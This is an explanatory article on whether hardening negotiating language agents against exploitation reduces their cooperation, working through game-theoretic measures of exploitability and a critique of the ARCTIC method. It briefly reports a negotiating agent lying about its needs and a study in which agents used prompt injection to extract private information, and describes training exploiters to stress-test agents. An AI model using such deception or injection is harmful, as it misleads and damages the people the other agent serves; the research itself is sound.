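# Low exploitability and cooperativeness in language agents: is there a trade-off?

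## Why might an agent that is hard to exploit be a poor partner?

A language agent is a language model that acts towards a goal over several steps, by sending messages, making offers or calling software tools. Companies and individuals have begun to let such agents bargain for them, often with agents that serve someone else. A bargaining agent may trust too readily and lose out to a partner that lies or breaks its word. It may also be so guarded that it turns down good deals with well-meaning partners. One question in cooperative AI research is whether protecting agents from exploitation makes them too guarded.

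Suppose two purchasing agents, A and B, have to divide ten pallets of copper and ten of aluminium, which their firms ordered jointly to get a supplier's bulk discount. Firm A makes motors, so a pallet of copper is worth 3 to it and a pallet of aluminium 1. Firm B makes window frames, so copper is worth 1 to it and aluminium 3. Neither agent knows the other's values. If both keep their values private, the obvious settlement is to halve everything, which is worth 20 to each firm. If both state their values truthfully, A can take all the copper and B all the aluminium, which is worth 30 to each.

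Now suppose that A speaks first. B learns that A hardly wants the aluminium, so B can count on getting all ten pallets of it and bargain only over the copper. B claims that its production line will stop without four pallets of copper, and A believes this and gives way. B gets 34 and A gets 18, which is 2 less than A would have got by saying nothing. The lie also leaves the firms with 52 between them instead of 60, because four pallets of copper went to the firm that values copper less.

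An agent that discloses nothing, believes nothing and insists on halving the order is safe from this trick. With an honest partner, though, both firms get 20 instead of the 30 each could have had.

Agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Hidden information can reduce the value of a deal even when the parties reach one. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyer agents with private knowledge of demand bargained with uninformed seller agents. Nearly every negotiation ended in agreement, but 21–34% of the available surplus was lost to delay alone, though delay doesn't always come from wariness. Confiding in a partner can also be less dangerous than it seems. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents bargaining over a car often identified the other side's priorities but did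 not reliably turn that knowledge into an advantage. Many current agents would therefore cheat less skilfully than B does in the example.

### What language adds

Designers of earlier automated negotiators usually fixed in advance which messages an agent could send and what each one meant. Language agents can negotiate without these rules. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a week-long classifieds market in which agents acted for 69 of its employees. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no preset protocol and no human approving the terms, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

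An agent that can write anything can explain why it needs the copper, propose a swap that the market's designers didn't anticipate, or promise a favour next month. It can also lie, for example by inventing a stopped production line. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they bind nobody and sending them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that such talk generally works better the more the parties' preferences agree. Under pure conflict it is useless, because if one side gains from a message being believed, the other side loses by believing it. Most bargaining falls between pure conflict and full agreement, so an agent has reason both to listen and to doubt what it hears.

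Agents that negotiate in language can also be exploited in ways that have little to do with bargaining skill. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in which one agent tried to extract private information by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the other model in an ordinary-looking message. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier work in which human negotiators exploited language models through adversarial prompts and persistence.

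### Three kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do, and a payoff is a number for how good the result is for one party. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one is better for all, as when two colleagues look for a free hour to meet. In a mixed-motive game, such as dividing the copper and aluminium, the parties can gain jointly but disagree over some outcomes. If games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games for two players with two moves each, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the vast majority involve at least some common interest.

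A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, such as moving from the halved order to the full swap. The security value is the highest average payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other side does.

In two-player zero-sum games, playing an equilibrium strategy is the same as giving the worst opponent nothing to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that picks each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee more, so 0 is the security value. Two agents that both play this way are also in Nash equilibrium. In every game of this class, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the security value. Playing cautiously also sacrifices no joint gain,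 because the two players' payoffs always sum to zero.

When there are joint gains, a welfare function is needed to score each outcome for both parties together. One such function is the sum of the payoffs, which ignores who gets them. Another is the product, which penalizes lopsided outcomes. A third is the minimum, which counts only the payoff of whoever does worst. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the product usually applies to each party's gain over what it would get with no agreement, a rule from the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining.

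The choice of welfare measure matters in the purchasing case. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing to either firm, the deal in which B cheats A scores higher than the even split by sum (52 against 40) and by product (612 against 400), but lower by minimum (18 against 20). A deal can therefore have a high welfare score even when one firm has taken advantage of the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

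The standard model of the purchasing agents' predicament is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are traditionally called temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). The purchasing example has the same order, with 34 for the successful liar, 30 for mutual honesty, 20 for mutual silence and 18 for the agent that was honest when the other was not.

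If the players meet once, defection gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does, 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would get more from mutual cooperation. The security value, the most a player can guarantee itself, is 1, and only an agent that always defects can guarantee it. An agent that cooperates with probability *p* averages 1 − *p* against a defector, so its guaranteed payoff falls as *p* rises. A partner that always cooperates with it averages 3*p*, which is zero if the agent always defects.

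Repetition changes this, because today's defection can have consequences tomorrow. Three simple strategies show how. Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. It is the simplest form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. Over ten rounds, the strategy in each row earns the following total against the partner in each column:

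| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always-defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

The most an agent can guarantee itself over ten rounds is 10 points. Always-defect secures this, but earns only 14 with a reciprocating partner when it could have earned 30. Tit-for-tat can fall to 9 but no lower, because it loses a point to a persistent defector only in the first round, whereas always-cooperate has no protection. Always-defect therefore guarantees one more point than tit-for-tat but gives up sixteen with a reciprocating partner.

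Fixing the game at ten rounds simplifies the arithmetic but undermines cooperation. Players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the end is open. Against tit-for-tat, a partner that defects once and then cooperates again gets 5 in the first round and 0 in the next, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 3 in each. If the chance of a further round is *d*, defecting once is better only when 5 exceeds 3 + 3*d*, which means *d* is below two thirds. Above that, no departure from cooperation raises a player's expected score, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

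Tit-for-tat became famous for performing best in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Dafoe and colleagues attribute its success to being nice, forgiving, easy to provoke, and clear enough for a partner to work out its strategy. As Baumann notes, later research showed that the matter is more complicated, and more generous variants can do better when a single defection would otherwise set off repeated retaliation. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models against 240 classical strategies and found them on a par with the best.

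The table also shows why it matters which partners an agent is tested with. In self-play, where an agent meets copies of itself, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both score 30, so the scores don't distinguish unconditional cooperation from reciprocity. Cross-play pairs an agent with agents trained separately, which may have other habits. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction.

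### Where the worry comes from

Most of the celebrated results in AI research on games came from backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all of which are zero-sum. Part of these games' appeal was mathematical, since a strategy with a worst-case guarantee is all a player needs in them. Baumann adds practical reasons: the games have a clear winner, programs are easy to benchmark (for example, against the human champion), and opponents are available at many skill levels. Dafoe and colleagues found that work on pure conflict made up around 10–15% of the multi-agent research cited by machine-learning papers, compared with 2% of that cited by economics papers.

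A designer who applies poker's aim of being unexploitable to purchasing may well end up with the agent that always halves the order. Researchers in cooperative AI, which Dafoe and colleagues proposed as a field of its own, have asked what should replace that aim where joint gains exist. Baumann argues that learning agents should reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium wherever one exists, and that reaching just any Nash equilibrium is too weak a goal. He also wants agents to resist exploitation without letting cooperation break down over different ideas of fairness. Both demands are reasonable, but stating them together does not show that one agent can meet them both.

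Anthropic now faces this problem in designing its agents. It has been consulting law firms about how agents should represent people in negotiations, and according to Colliander, citing the Financial Times, it is weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". There has been little evidence to settle the question. In April 2026, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still described language agents as largely untested in mixed-motive settings where rivals need each other's short-term help.

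The question of a trade-off has two parts. The first is whether the structure of a situation forces any agent that is safe against an exploiter to give up gains with a well-meaning partner. An exploiter gains by taking advantage of an agent's trust, flexibility or errors, while a well-meaning partner wants a mutually beneficial deal and will keep to it. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma does force this trade-off. Over repeated rounds the loss seems much smaller, at least while nobody makes mistakes. The parties can sometimes change the structure. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does would remove even the one-shot dilemma, and if a neutral model received both firms' needs in confidence, neither agent would have to state its firm's needs first. How much of the trade-off is forced also depends on which of several competing measures of exploitation one uses.

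The other question concerns hardening, meaning any training, prompt or added defence intended to make an agent harder to exploit. Developers write instructions to be suspicious, train against hostile partners and add filters rather than compute optimal strategies for their agents, and any of these measures could reduce cooperation more than the situation requires. For example, a purchasing agent that has learned to treat every stated need as a trick will halve the order with an honest partner even after years of fair dealing, though nothing in the structure of the game requires it to.

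## What counts as being exploited when interests only partly conflict?

Researchers use "exploitability" for several quantities. In work on poker, it usually means how much an agent loses to the opponent that plays best against it. *ApproxED* (2023), which presents methods for computing equilibria, uses it to mean how much players can gain by changing their own strategies. These two quantities are closely related in zero-sum games, so using one word for both does little harm there. In a mixed-motive game, however, an agent can score perfectly on one and poorly on the other.

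When an agent with strategy *s* meets a partner with strategy *t*, the agent's average payoff is *u*(*s*, *t*) and the partner's is *w*(*s*, *t*). The agent's security value, *v*, is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy is the gap between the security value and what the strategy earns against its worst opponent:

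exploitability of *s* = *v* − min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*)

In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 1/4 and the agent's exploitability is 1/4. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) scores a pair of strategies by averaging the two players' gaps. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. A model reads a table of payoffs and proposes a strategy for each side, and its reward falls as the exploitability of the pair rises.

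The deviation gain looks at the other side of the table. It is the amount a partner gains by switching from its expected behaviour, *t*, to its best response against the agent:

deviation gain = max over *t*′ of *w*(*s*, *t*′) − *w*(*s*, *t*)

In a zero-sum game, the partner's payoff is the negative of the agent's, so the partner's best response also hurts the agent most. The deviation gain is therefore *u*(*s*, *t*) minus the agent's worst-case payoff. At an equilibrium, *u*(*s*, *t*) equals *v*, so the deviation gain equals the exploitability, and both are zero.

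Away from equilibrium, the amount a player could gain by switching strategies can differ from the amount its current strategy loses to its worst opponent, but the totals for the pair still agree. If one player always plays rock and the other always plays scissors, the scissors player could gain 2 by switching to paper and the rock player could gain nothing, for a total of 2. Each strategy loses 1 to its worst opponent, which also adds up to 2.

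### Where the measures separate

The security shortfall applies the poker formula, *v* minus the agent's payoff with the worst partner, to games that are not zero-sum. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, call a strategy ε-safe if its shortfall is at most ε. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, cooperating is 1-safe, because a cooperator gets 0 against a defector, while defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.

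In a zero-sum game such as chess, hurting an opponent helps the player who does it, but in other games the partner that does an agent the most harm may also harm itself. Roman and colleagues use the example of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. If both hunt the stag, each gets 1. If only one does, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3/4 from smaller game. If both hunt smaller game, each gets 1/4. Hunting the stag has a shortfall of 1/4, because it yields 0 if the partner leaves, while hunting smaller game guarantees at least 1/4. But the partner's deviation gain is zero, because leaving would cut its own payoff from 1 to 3/4.

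In the game of Chicken, the measures differ in the opposite direction. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) uses payoffs of 0.5 each if both give way and 0 each if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. A driver that always gives way gets at least 0.25, which is the security value, so its shortfall is zero. But a partner that was expected to give way too gains 0.5 by driving on.

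A designer might hope to avoid the choice by computing an equilibrium and playing that. Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, discusses a small game, due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which this goes wrong. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Agent plays bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

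In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move half the time and the agent averages 3. If the agent mixes this way but the partner always plays right, the agent averages 2. The agent could have guaranteed itself 3 by playing top three quarters of the time, so the equilibrium strategy has a shortfall of 1, and even in equilibrium it does no better than the safe strategy. However, the safe strategy has a deviation gain of 1 if the partner was expected to mix equally, because the partner can raise its average from 3.5 to 4.5 by always playing left. The agent still averages 3 when the partner does this, so a deviation gain does not necessarily lower the agent's payoff.

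The two measures rest on different assumptions about partners. Equilibrium play assumes that the other side is rational, while maximin play, which secures *v*, assumes that it wants to minimize the agent's payoff even at its own expense (Ganzfried 2022, *Safe Equilibrium*). Ganzfried proposes choosing a probability that the partner is hostile and otherwise treating it as rational. In his version of Chicken, where each driver loses 10 in a crash, a driver can keep to the mixed equilibrium if that probability is at most 10%, but should always give way if it is higher. Ganzfried also writes this probability as ε, although in "ε-safe" play ε is an amount of payoff.

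With more than two agents, several may deviate together. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, a benchmark built on the board game Diplomacy, extend the deviation gain to coalitions of a given size:

coalition deviation gain = max over coalitions *C* of (min over members *i* of *C* of *i*'s gain from the joint deviation)

The formula uses the smallest gain in a coalition because a coalition is unlikely to form unless every member profits. If one pair of agents could gain 4 and 1 by deviating together and another pair could gain 2 and 2, the measure is 2, the larger of the two pairs' smallest gains. For coalitions of one, a value of zero means that the agents are in Nash equilibrium. The formula leaves out side payments, which a member that gains a lot might use to buy the help of one that would otherwise lose.

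### Three strategies compared

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that we can infer little about joint welfare from a perfect worst-case score. The next table gives long-run averages per round when nobody makes mistakes. The deviation gain is how much a partner could increase its payoff by departing from self-play.

| | Security shortfall | Deviation gain | Payoff in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
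| **Always-defect** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Always-defect never averages less than 1, and a partner that stops defecting against it lowers its own payoff. Always-cooperate can average 0, and a partner that switches to defection raises its own payoff from 3 to 5. Against a persistent defector, tit-for-tat scores one point less in total than always-defect would, which makes almost no difference to its average over a long enough run. Steady cooperation is still the partner's best response to tit-for-tat.

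An agent with a perfect worst-case score can therefore reach either the worst or the best joint result available in this game. A developer who trained only to reduce the values in the first two columns would have no reason to prefer tit-for-tat to always-defect.

Mutual defection has a deviation gain of zero because the measure applies to a whole profile of strategies, and neither defector can do better by changing strategy alone. The measure can also hide exploitation, depending on how the partner is expected to behave. If an agent that always cooperates is paired with a partner that already defects in every round, the partner's deviation gain is zero, because it already gets 5 a round and cannot do better. A deviation gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states what the partner was expected to do.

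### Squeezed, but above the guarantee

The security shortfall has a different weakness, which matters a good deal for agents that negotiate. If either side can walk away, the most an agent can guarantee itself is usually the payoff from no deal, which is zero in the purchasing example. Suppose firm B talks firm A's agent into accepting one pallet of aluminium, worth 1 to A, while B takes the other nineteen, worth 37 to B. A has done better than its guarantee, so the deal adds nothing to its agent's shortfall. A deal adds to the shortfall only if it is worse for the agent than no deal. Roman and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, which protects an agent against adversaries but not against a partner that pushes it below its fair share while leaving it above *v*.

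Chicken is an even clearer case. If one driver commits to driving on, the other's best reply is to give way, which earns it 0.25 while the bully gets 1. The bullied driver still gets no less than its security value, and both drivers are playing best responses, so the deviation gain is also zero.

To deal with bullying, DiGiovanni and Tewari bring in a standard of fairness. They use the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In Chicken the drivers reach it by taking turns to give way, for an average of 0.625 each. Let *V* be the value the agent regards as fair for itself, *F* the partner's fair share, and η a small tolerance. In plain terms, the agent is exploitable if some partner strategy *t* meets both of these conditions:

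max over *s*′ of *u*(*s*′, *t*) < *V* − η, and *w*(*s*, *t*) > *F*

The first condition means that no strategy would have earned the agent roughly its fair value against this partner, and the second means that the partner gains by denying it that value. A driver that never gives way meets both conditions against an agent that yields to it. A driver that copies the other's previous move fails the first, because an agent facing it can average 0.625 by alternating. An agent can pass this test without ever receiving *V*, as long as it makes sure that a partner doesn't gain by denying it *V*. DiGiovanni and Tewari built an algorithm that does this by enforcing the fair solution.

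Their formal definition is narrower than the plain version. It covers only partners that follow a fixed rule with a short memory and would exceed their fair share even against the agent's maximin strategy. No partner meets the second condition in the prisoner's dilemma, where the maximin strategy is always-defect and partners average at most 1 against it, below the fair share of 3. Always-cooperate therefore passes, although a defector gets 5 a round against it. The plain version fails always-cooperate, but always-defect passes both versions because no partner gets more than its fair share against it. Under any version, somebody also has to choose *V*, and well-meaning partners may choose differently.

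### Earning less than the partner

The last measure compares the two players' payoffs directly:

most the agent can be out-earned by = max over *t* of (*w*(*s*, *t*) − *u*(*s*, *t*))

Theorists of repeated games have studied strategies that never let the other player come out ahead. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call such a strategy a "rival", and call a strategy a "partner" if it is generous and achieves mutual cooperation. By exhaustive enumeration, they found strategies that are both. Always-defect is a rival too, so measuring exploitation by how far the other player comes out ahead also gives a perfect score to the agent that does worst in self-play.

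The comparison does detect a kind of pressure that the shortfall misses. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes extortionate strategies, which hold the player's payoff above its opponent's by a fixed ratio. Suppose an extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma demands three times its partner's gain over mutual defection. If the partner gives in and always cooperates, the extortioner needs to cooperate in only 7 of every 11 rounds. It then averages about 3.73 per round and its partner about 1.91, which is still above the partner's security value of 1.

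Unequal gains are often harmless, though. Suppose the purchasing agents reach an honest deal in which A takes eight pallets of copper and B takes the other two and all the aluminium. A gets 24 and B gets 32. Both do better than the 20 they would each get by halving everything, but A gets 8 less than B. An agent trained to avoid being out-earned would reject this deal for the even split, leaving its own firm 4 worse off and the other 12 worse off. An agent trained to get ahead might learn extortion itself.

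### Searching for the worst partner

All five measures require finding a maximum or minimum over everything the partner could do, which is manageable when the partner has only two moves. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports tests with matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. An opponent fitted to half of the replies from the model GPT-6 Luna earned 23.6% more than its equilibrium payoff on the other half, and 3.7% more when the model had access to a randomizer. Even in this simple game, there were too few replies to determine precisely how much an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities could gain. With the randomizer, the gain could have been anywhere from 0 to 18.5%.

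In larger games, exploitability is too hard to compute exactly. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues note that nobody can compute a best response across all of them. The problem is worse in free text. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token messages, before counting any replies.

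To estimate exploitability, researchers freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it. The worst possible partner can do at least as much damage as this exploiter, so the result is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. How loose the bound is depends on the exploiter. Timbers and colleagues tested two kinds on simple strategies in a reduced form of hold'em, where they knew each strategy's true exploitability. Against a player that always calls, their learned exploiter found 69% of the true exploitability and a search using poker heuristics found 99%. Against a player that moves at random, the learned exploiter found 99% and the heuristic search found 65%.

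The amount of training also affects whether a search finds an exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a game called Trust-and-Split. It did poorly at first and began to exploit the larger model only after roughly 50 training steps. Someone who stopped at step 40 might have concluded that the larger model was safe. Prompting a model to look for exploits may also miss them. Mukobi and colleagues first tried instructing language models to exploit the other players, but this was much less effective than using a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

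In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) checked their search for weaknesses in their Liar's Poker agent by giving the exploiter hidden layers four times as large. The larger exploiter did no better, which is encouraging, but they still call their exploitability estimate a lower bound because a better exploiter might exist.

Outside zero-sum games, the exploiter's objective also matters. Most trained exploiters maximize their own reward, which is the right objective for estimating a deviation gain. Measuring the security shortfall instead requires a partner that minimizes the agent's payoff, regardless of its own. A reward-maximizing exploiter would keep hunting the stag with a cooperative agent and never reveal the shortfall of 1/4.

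A low exploitability score may therefore only reflect a weak search, although a high one does establish a weakness. This matters especially when developers test a hardened agent. If they reuse the old exploiter, a lower score may mean only that the old tricks have stopped working, so they need to train a new exploiter against the hardened agent with at least as much effort.

The effort needed to exploit an agent is also informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, and they suggest measuring how much training it takes to find the weakness. Likewise, a purchasing agent that gives up four pallets only when told one elaborate lie may have the same worst-case score as one that gives them up to anyone who asks.

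## Does safety against the worst partner cost cooperation in the long run?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, complete safety rules out cooperation, because any chance of cooperating lowers an agent's worst-case expected payoff. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that each cooperate with probability *p* average 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises from 1 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. At *p* = 0.1, each agent's average rises by 0.29, while its worst-case expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.9. Many designers would accept that small loss of safety for the gain.

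Roman and colleagues call this conflict unavoidable but argue that it nearly disappears over a long interaction. Whether they are right depends partly on how one measures the loss, but more on how the partner reacts to an agent that starts cautiously.

### What repetition makes possible

The folk theorem is the classic result on repeated games with no fixed end. If the players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its security value can result from an equilibrium. The players follow a sequence of moves that produces those averages. If one deviates, the other switches to moves that hold the deviator down to its security value, so the deviator's one-time gain is followed by a loss in every later round.

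Grim trigger is the simplest strategy of this kind. It cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − δ), while a defection brings 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

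If δ is the chance of a further round, the relationship has to last two rounds on average. Tit-for-tat punishes less, so its threshold for δ is higher, at two thirds, which corresponds to three rounds on average.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are also nearly safe. Each can fall at most one point in total below its guarantee, or 0.001 points per round over a thousand rounds. An agent can therefore be safe against the worst partner, as measured by its long-run average payoff, and still cooperate fully with a partner that reciprocates.

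The folk theorem doesn't guarantee that players will cooperate, however. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and so are some very lopsided arrangements. If the agent always cooperates while its partner defects in every second round, the agent averages 1.5 and the partner 4. Since both averages exceed 1, sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement, with the partner threatening to defect forever if the agent stops cooperating.

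A known last round removes these threats, as it did in the ten-round game. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result that if the one-shot game has a single Nash equilibrium, then playing it in every round is the only equilibrium of the finite game in which every threat is credible. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this result the Chainstore Paradox. But economists in the 1980s found that equilibria close to full cooperation exist even in finite games if the players are machines with a limited number of internal states, roughly because such machines cannot count down to the last round.

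### Risking only what has been won

One lost point per relationship may still be too much. An agent that deals with thousands of strangers can lose a point to each of them, and an exploiter that returns under a new name can take another point. Roman and colleagues therefore ask how much cooperation is possible if an agent may lose only a small fraction of a point in total. They call this allowance "risk capital". An agent with risk capital ε is ε-safe over the whole interaction.

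The central rule comes from earlier work by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm. At any moment, the agent may risk its initial budget plus whatever it has won so far, on average, above its guarantee. If a partner has been generous, the agent can risk those winnings by trusting the partner. If the partner then turns hostile, the agent loses at most those winnings and the initial budget.

Let *a*ₖ be the probability with which the agent cooperates in round *k*, counting from zero. If the partner defects, cooperating costs the agent the difference between the punishment and sucker payoffs, *P* − *S*. The rule therefore permits

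*a*ₖ = (ε + winnings so far) / (*P* − *S*), up to a maximum of 1.

The winnings depend on the partner. Roman and colleagues consider one that starts by defecting and then cooperates more the more the agent cooperated in the previous round. In the best case, the agent wins *d* × *a*ₖ₋₁ in round *k*, where *d* is a constant. Each round therefore adds the winnings from one more round to the budget, which gives

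*a*ₖ = *a*ₖ₋₁ + *C* × *a*ₖ₋₂, where *C* = *d* / (*P* − *S*).

When *C* is 1, this rule generates the Fibonacci numbers. If *P* − *S* is also 1, an agent with a budget of 0.01 can cooperate with probabilities 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13, 0.21, 0.34, 0.55 and 0.89 in successive rounds, and then fully. The probabilities grow by a factor of about 1.618 per round, the golden ratio. By the paper's formula, a budget of 0.01 allows full cooperation after about 10 rounds and a budget of 0.001 after about 15. Making the budget ten times smaller adds only about five rounds of caution, and the delay doesn't depend on how long the relationship lasts.

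### Checking the proof

The formal statement, Proposition 5, gives a lower bound on what an ε-safe agent must give up with a reciprocating partner. It also includes the claim that some agent gives up no more than this minimum. The argument that an agent can be safe while giving up little depends on this claim, and its proof contains several slips.

- The proof starts the growth at ε, but by its own formula the first permitted probability is ε/(*P* − *S*). The paper scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes *P* − *S* equal to 1/4 in its prisoner's dilemma, so the agent may start four times higher. With *C* = 1 and a budget of 0.01, it would then reach full cooperation after 8 rounds.
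- The proof uses 1.618*ᵗ* for the growth when *C* is 1, but this is only an upper limit. The first two probabilities are equal, so the true sequence lags slightly. The recurrence takes 11 and 16 rounds where the formula gives 10 and 15.
- The last step leaves out the security value that the agent still collects while it is being cautious. If the cautious phase lasts *I* rounds, the printed bound overstates the sacrifice by *I* times the security value.

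More seriously, the claim that the bound is exact ignores the payoff the agent loses by cooperating. With the standard payoffs, if the agent cooperates with probability *a* and the partner with probability *q*, the agent's expected payoff is 4*q* − *a* − *aq*, but the best case counts only the 4*q*.

Suppose the partner's probability of cooperating equals the agent's in the previous round. With the spending included, a budget of 0.01 lets the agent cooperate with probabilities of 0.01, 0, 0.04, 0, 0.16, 0, 0.64 and 0 in successive rounds, and then fully. The agent spends its whole budget in one round and gets back four times as much in the next. Full cooperation still comes after 8 rounds, and a budget ten times smaller adds two more. The corrections therefore don't change the main conclusion that the length of the cautious phase grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

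Roman and colleagues also make an assumption that matters more in practice: that the partner can see the agent's intended probability of cooperating, as if it could read the agent's mind or code. Most partners see only the move. Suppose a partner defects until it sees the agent cooperate, then copies the agent's moves. Until the agent makes its first cooperative move, it can't tell this partner from a permanent defector. An agent that may lose at most 0.01 points to a defector can therefore make that first move in at most 1% of its relationships, and in the rest both sides defect forever.

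The agent can avoid this if it can cooperate by degrees. The two purchasing agents could swap a single pallet before they swap ten. The numbers in the recurrence then stand for the size of the exchange, which the partner can see and match. Where a deal is all or nothing, the agent has to risk the full point or rely on its partner to go first. If the partner goes first, even an agent with no budget can cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 by defecting in the first round, 0 in the second, when it cooperates and tit-for-tat retaliates, and 3 a round from then on. In total, it earns one point less than if it had cooperated from the start.

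### How the method performed

Roman and colleagues built an algorithm called ARCTIC to put the rule into practice. The agent acts as if its partner were a reciprocator with probability ε and an adversary otherwise, plays its best response to that mixture, and then adjusts ε by its expected winnings or losses. It normally starts with ε = 0. The researchers trained small neural networks this way and had them play 100 rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The table gives ARCTIC's average total. An "ordinary learner" is a network trained by standard reinforcement learning.

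| | Prisoner's dilemma, starting budget 0 | Prisoner's dilemma, starting budget 1 | Stag hunt, starting budget 0 | Stag hunt, starting budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With an adversary** | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |
| **With a copy of itself** | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| **With an ordinary learner** | 24.83 | 24.65 | 94.31 | 95.19 |
| **Security value** | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Full cooperation** | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 |

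ARCTIC's safety results are good, but its cooperation results are much weaker. When it started with no budget, it lost less than 0.2 to an adversary, whereas an agent trained only to expect reciprocity scored 9.89 against the adversary in the prisoner's dilemma. In self-play in the same game, ARCTIC gained only 9 of the 50 points between permanent defection and full cooperation.

Part of that gap comes from the set-up. Training used a cooperation threshold of 0.5, so the imagined reciprocator required the agent to cooperate only half the time. Two players that each cooperate at random half the time would total 50, so 75 was not a realistic target. Even the agents trained to expect reciprocity reached only 55.21 with each other. Compared with 50, ARCTIC's 34.12 is still low, but the 45.35 it scored with a starting budget of 1 is fairly close.

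That explanation doesn't apply to the stag hunt, where ordinary learners scored 99.53 with each other but two copies of ARCTIC scored only 27.02. Under a strict reading of the rule, two agents with no budget should never start to cooperate, since neither can win anything until the other takes a risk. The little cooperation that did occur probably began with random moves. A starting budget of 1 raised the score to 73.36 and increased losses against the adversary by only 0.25, about what a hunter loses by going after the stag alone once. In this experiment, requiring perfect safety therefore reduced cooperation much more than requiring near-perfect safety.

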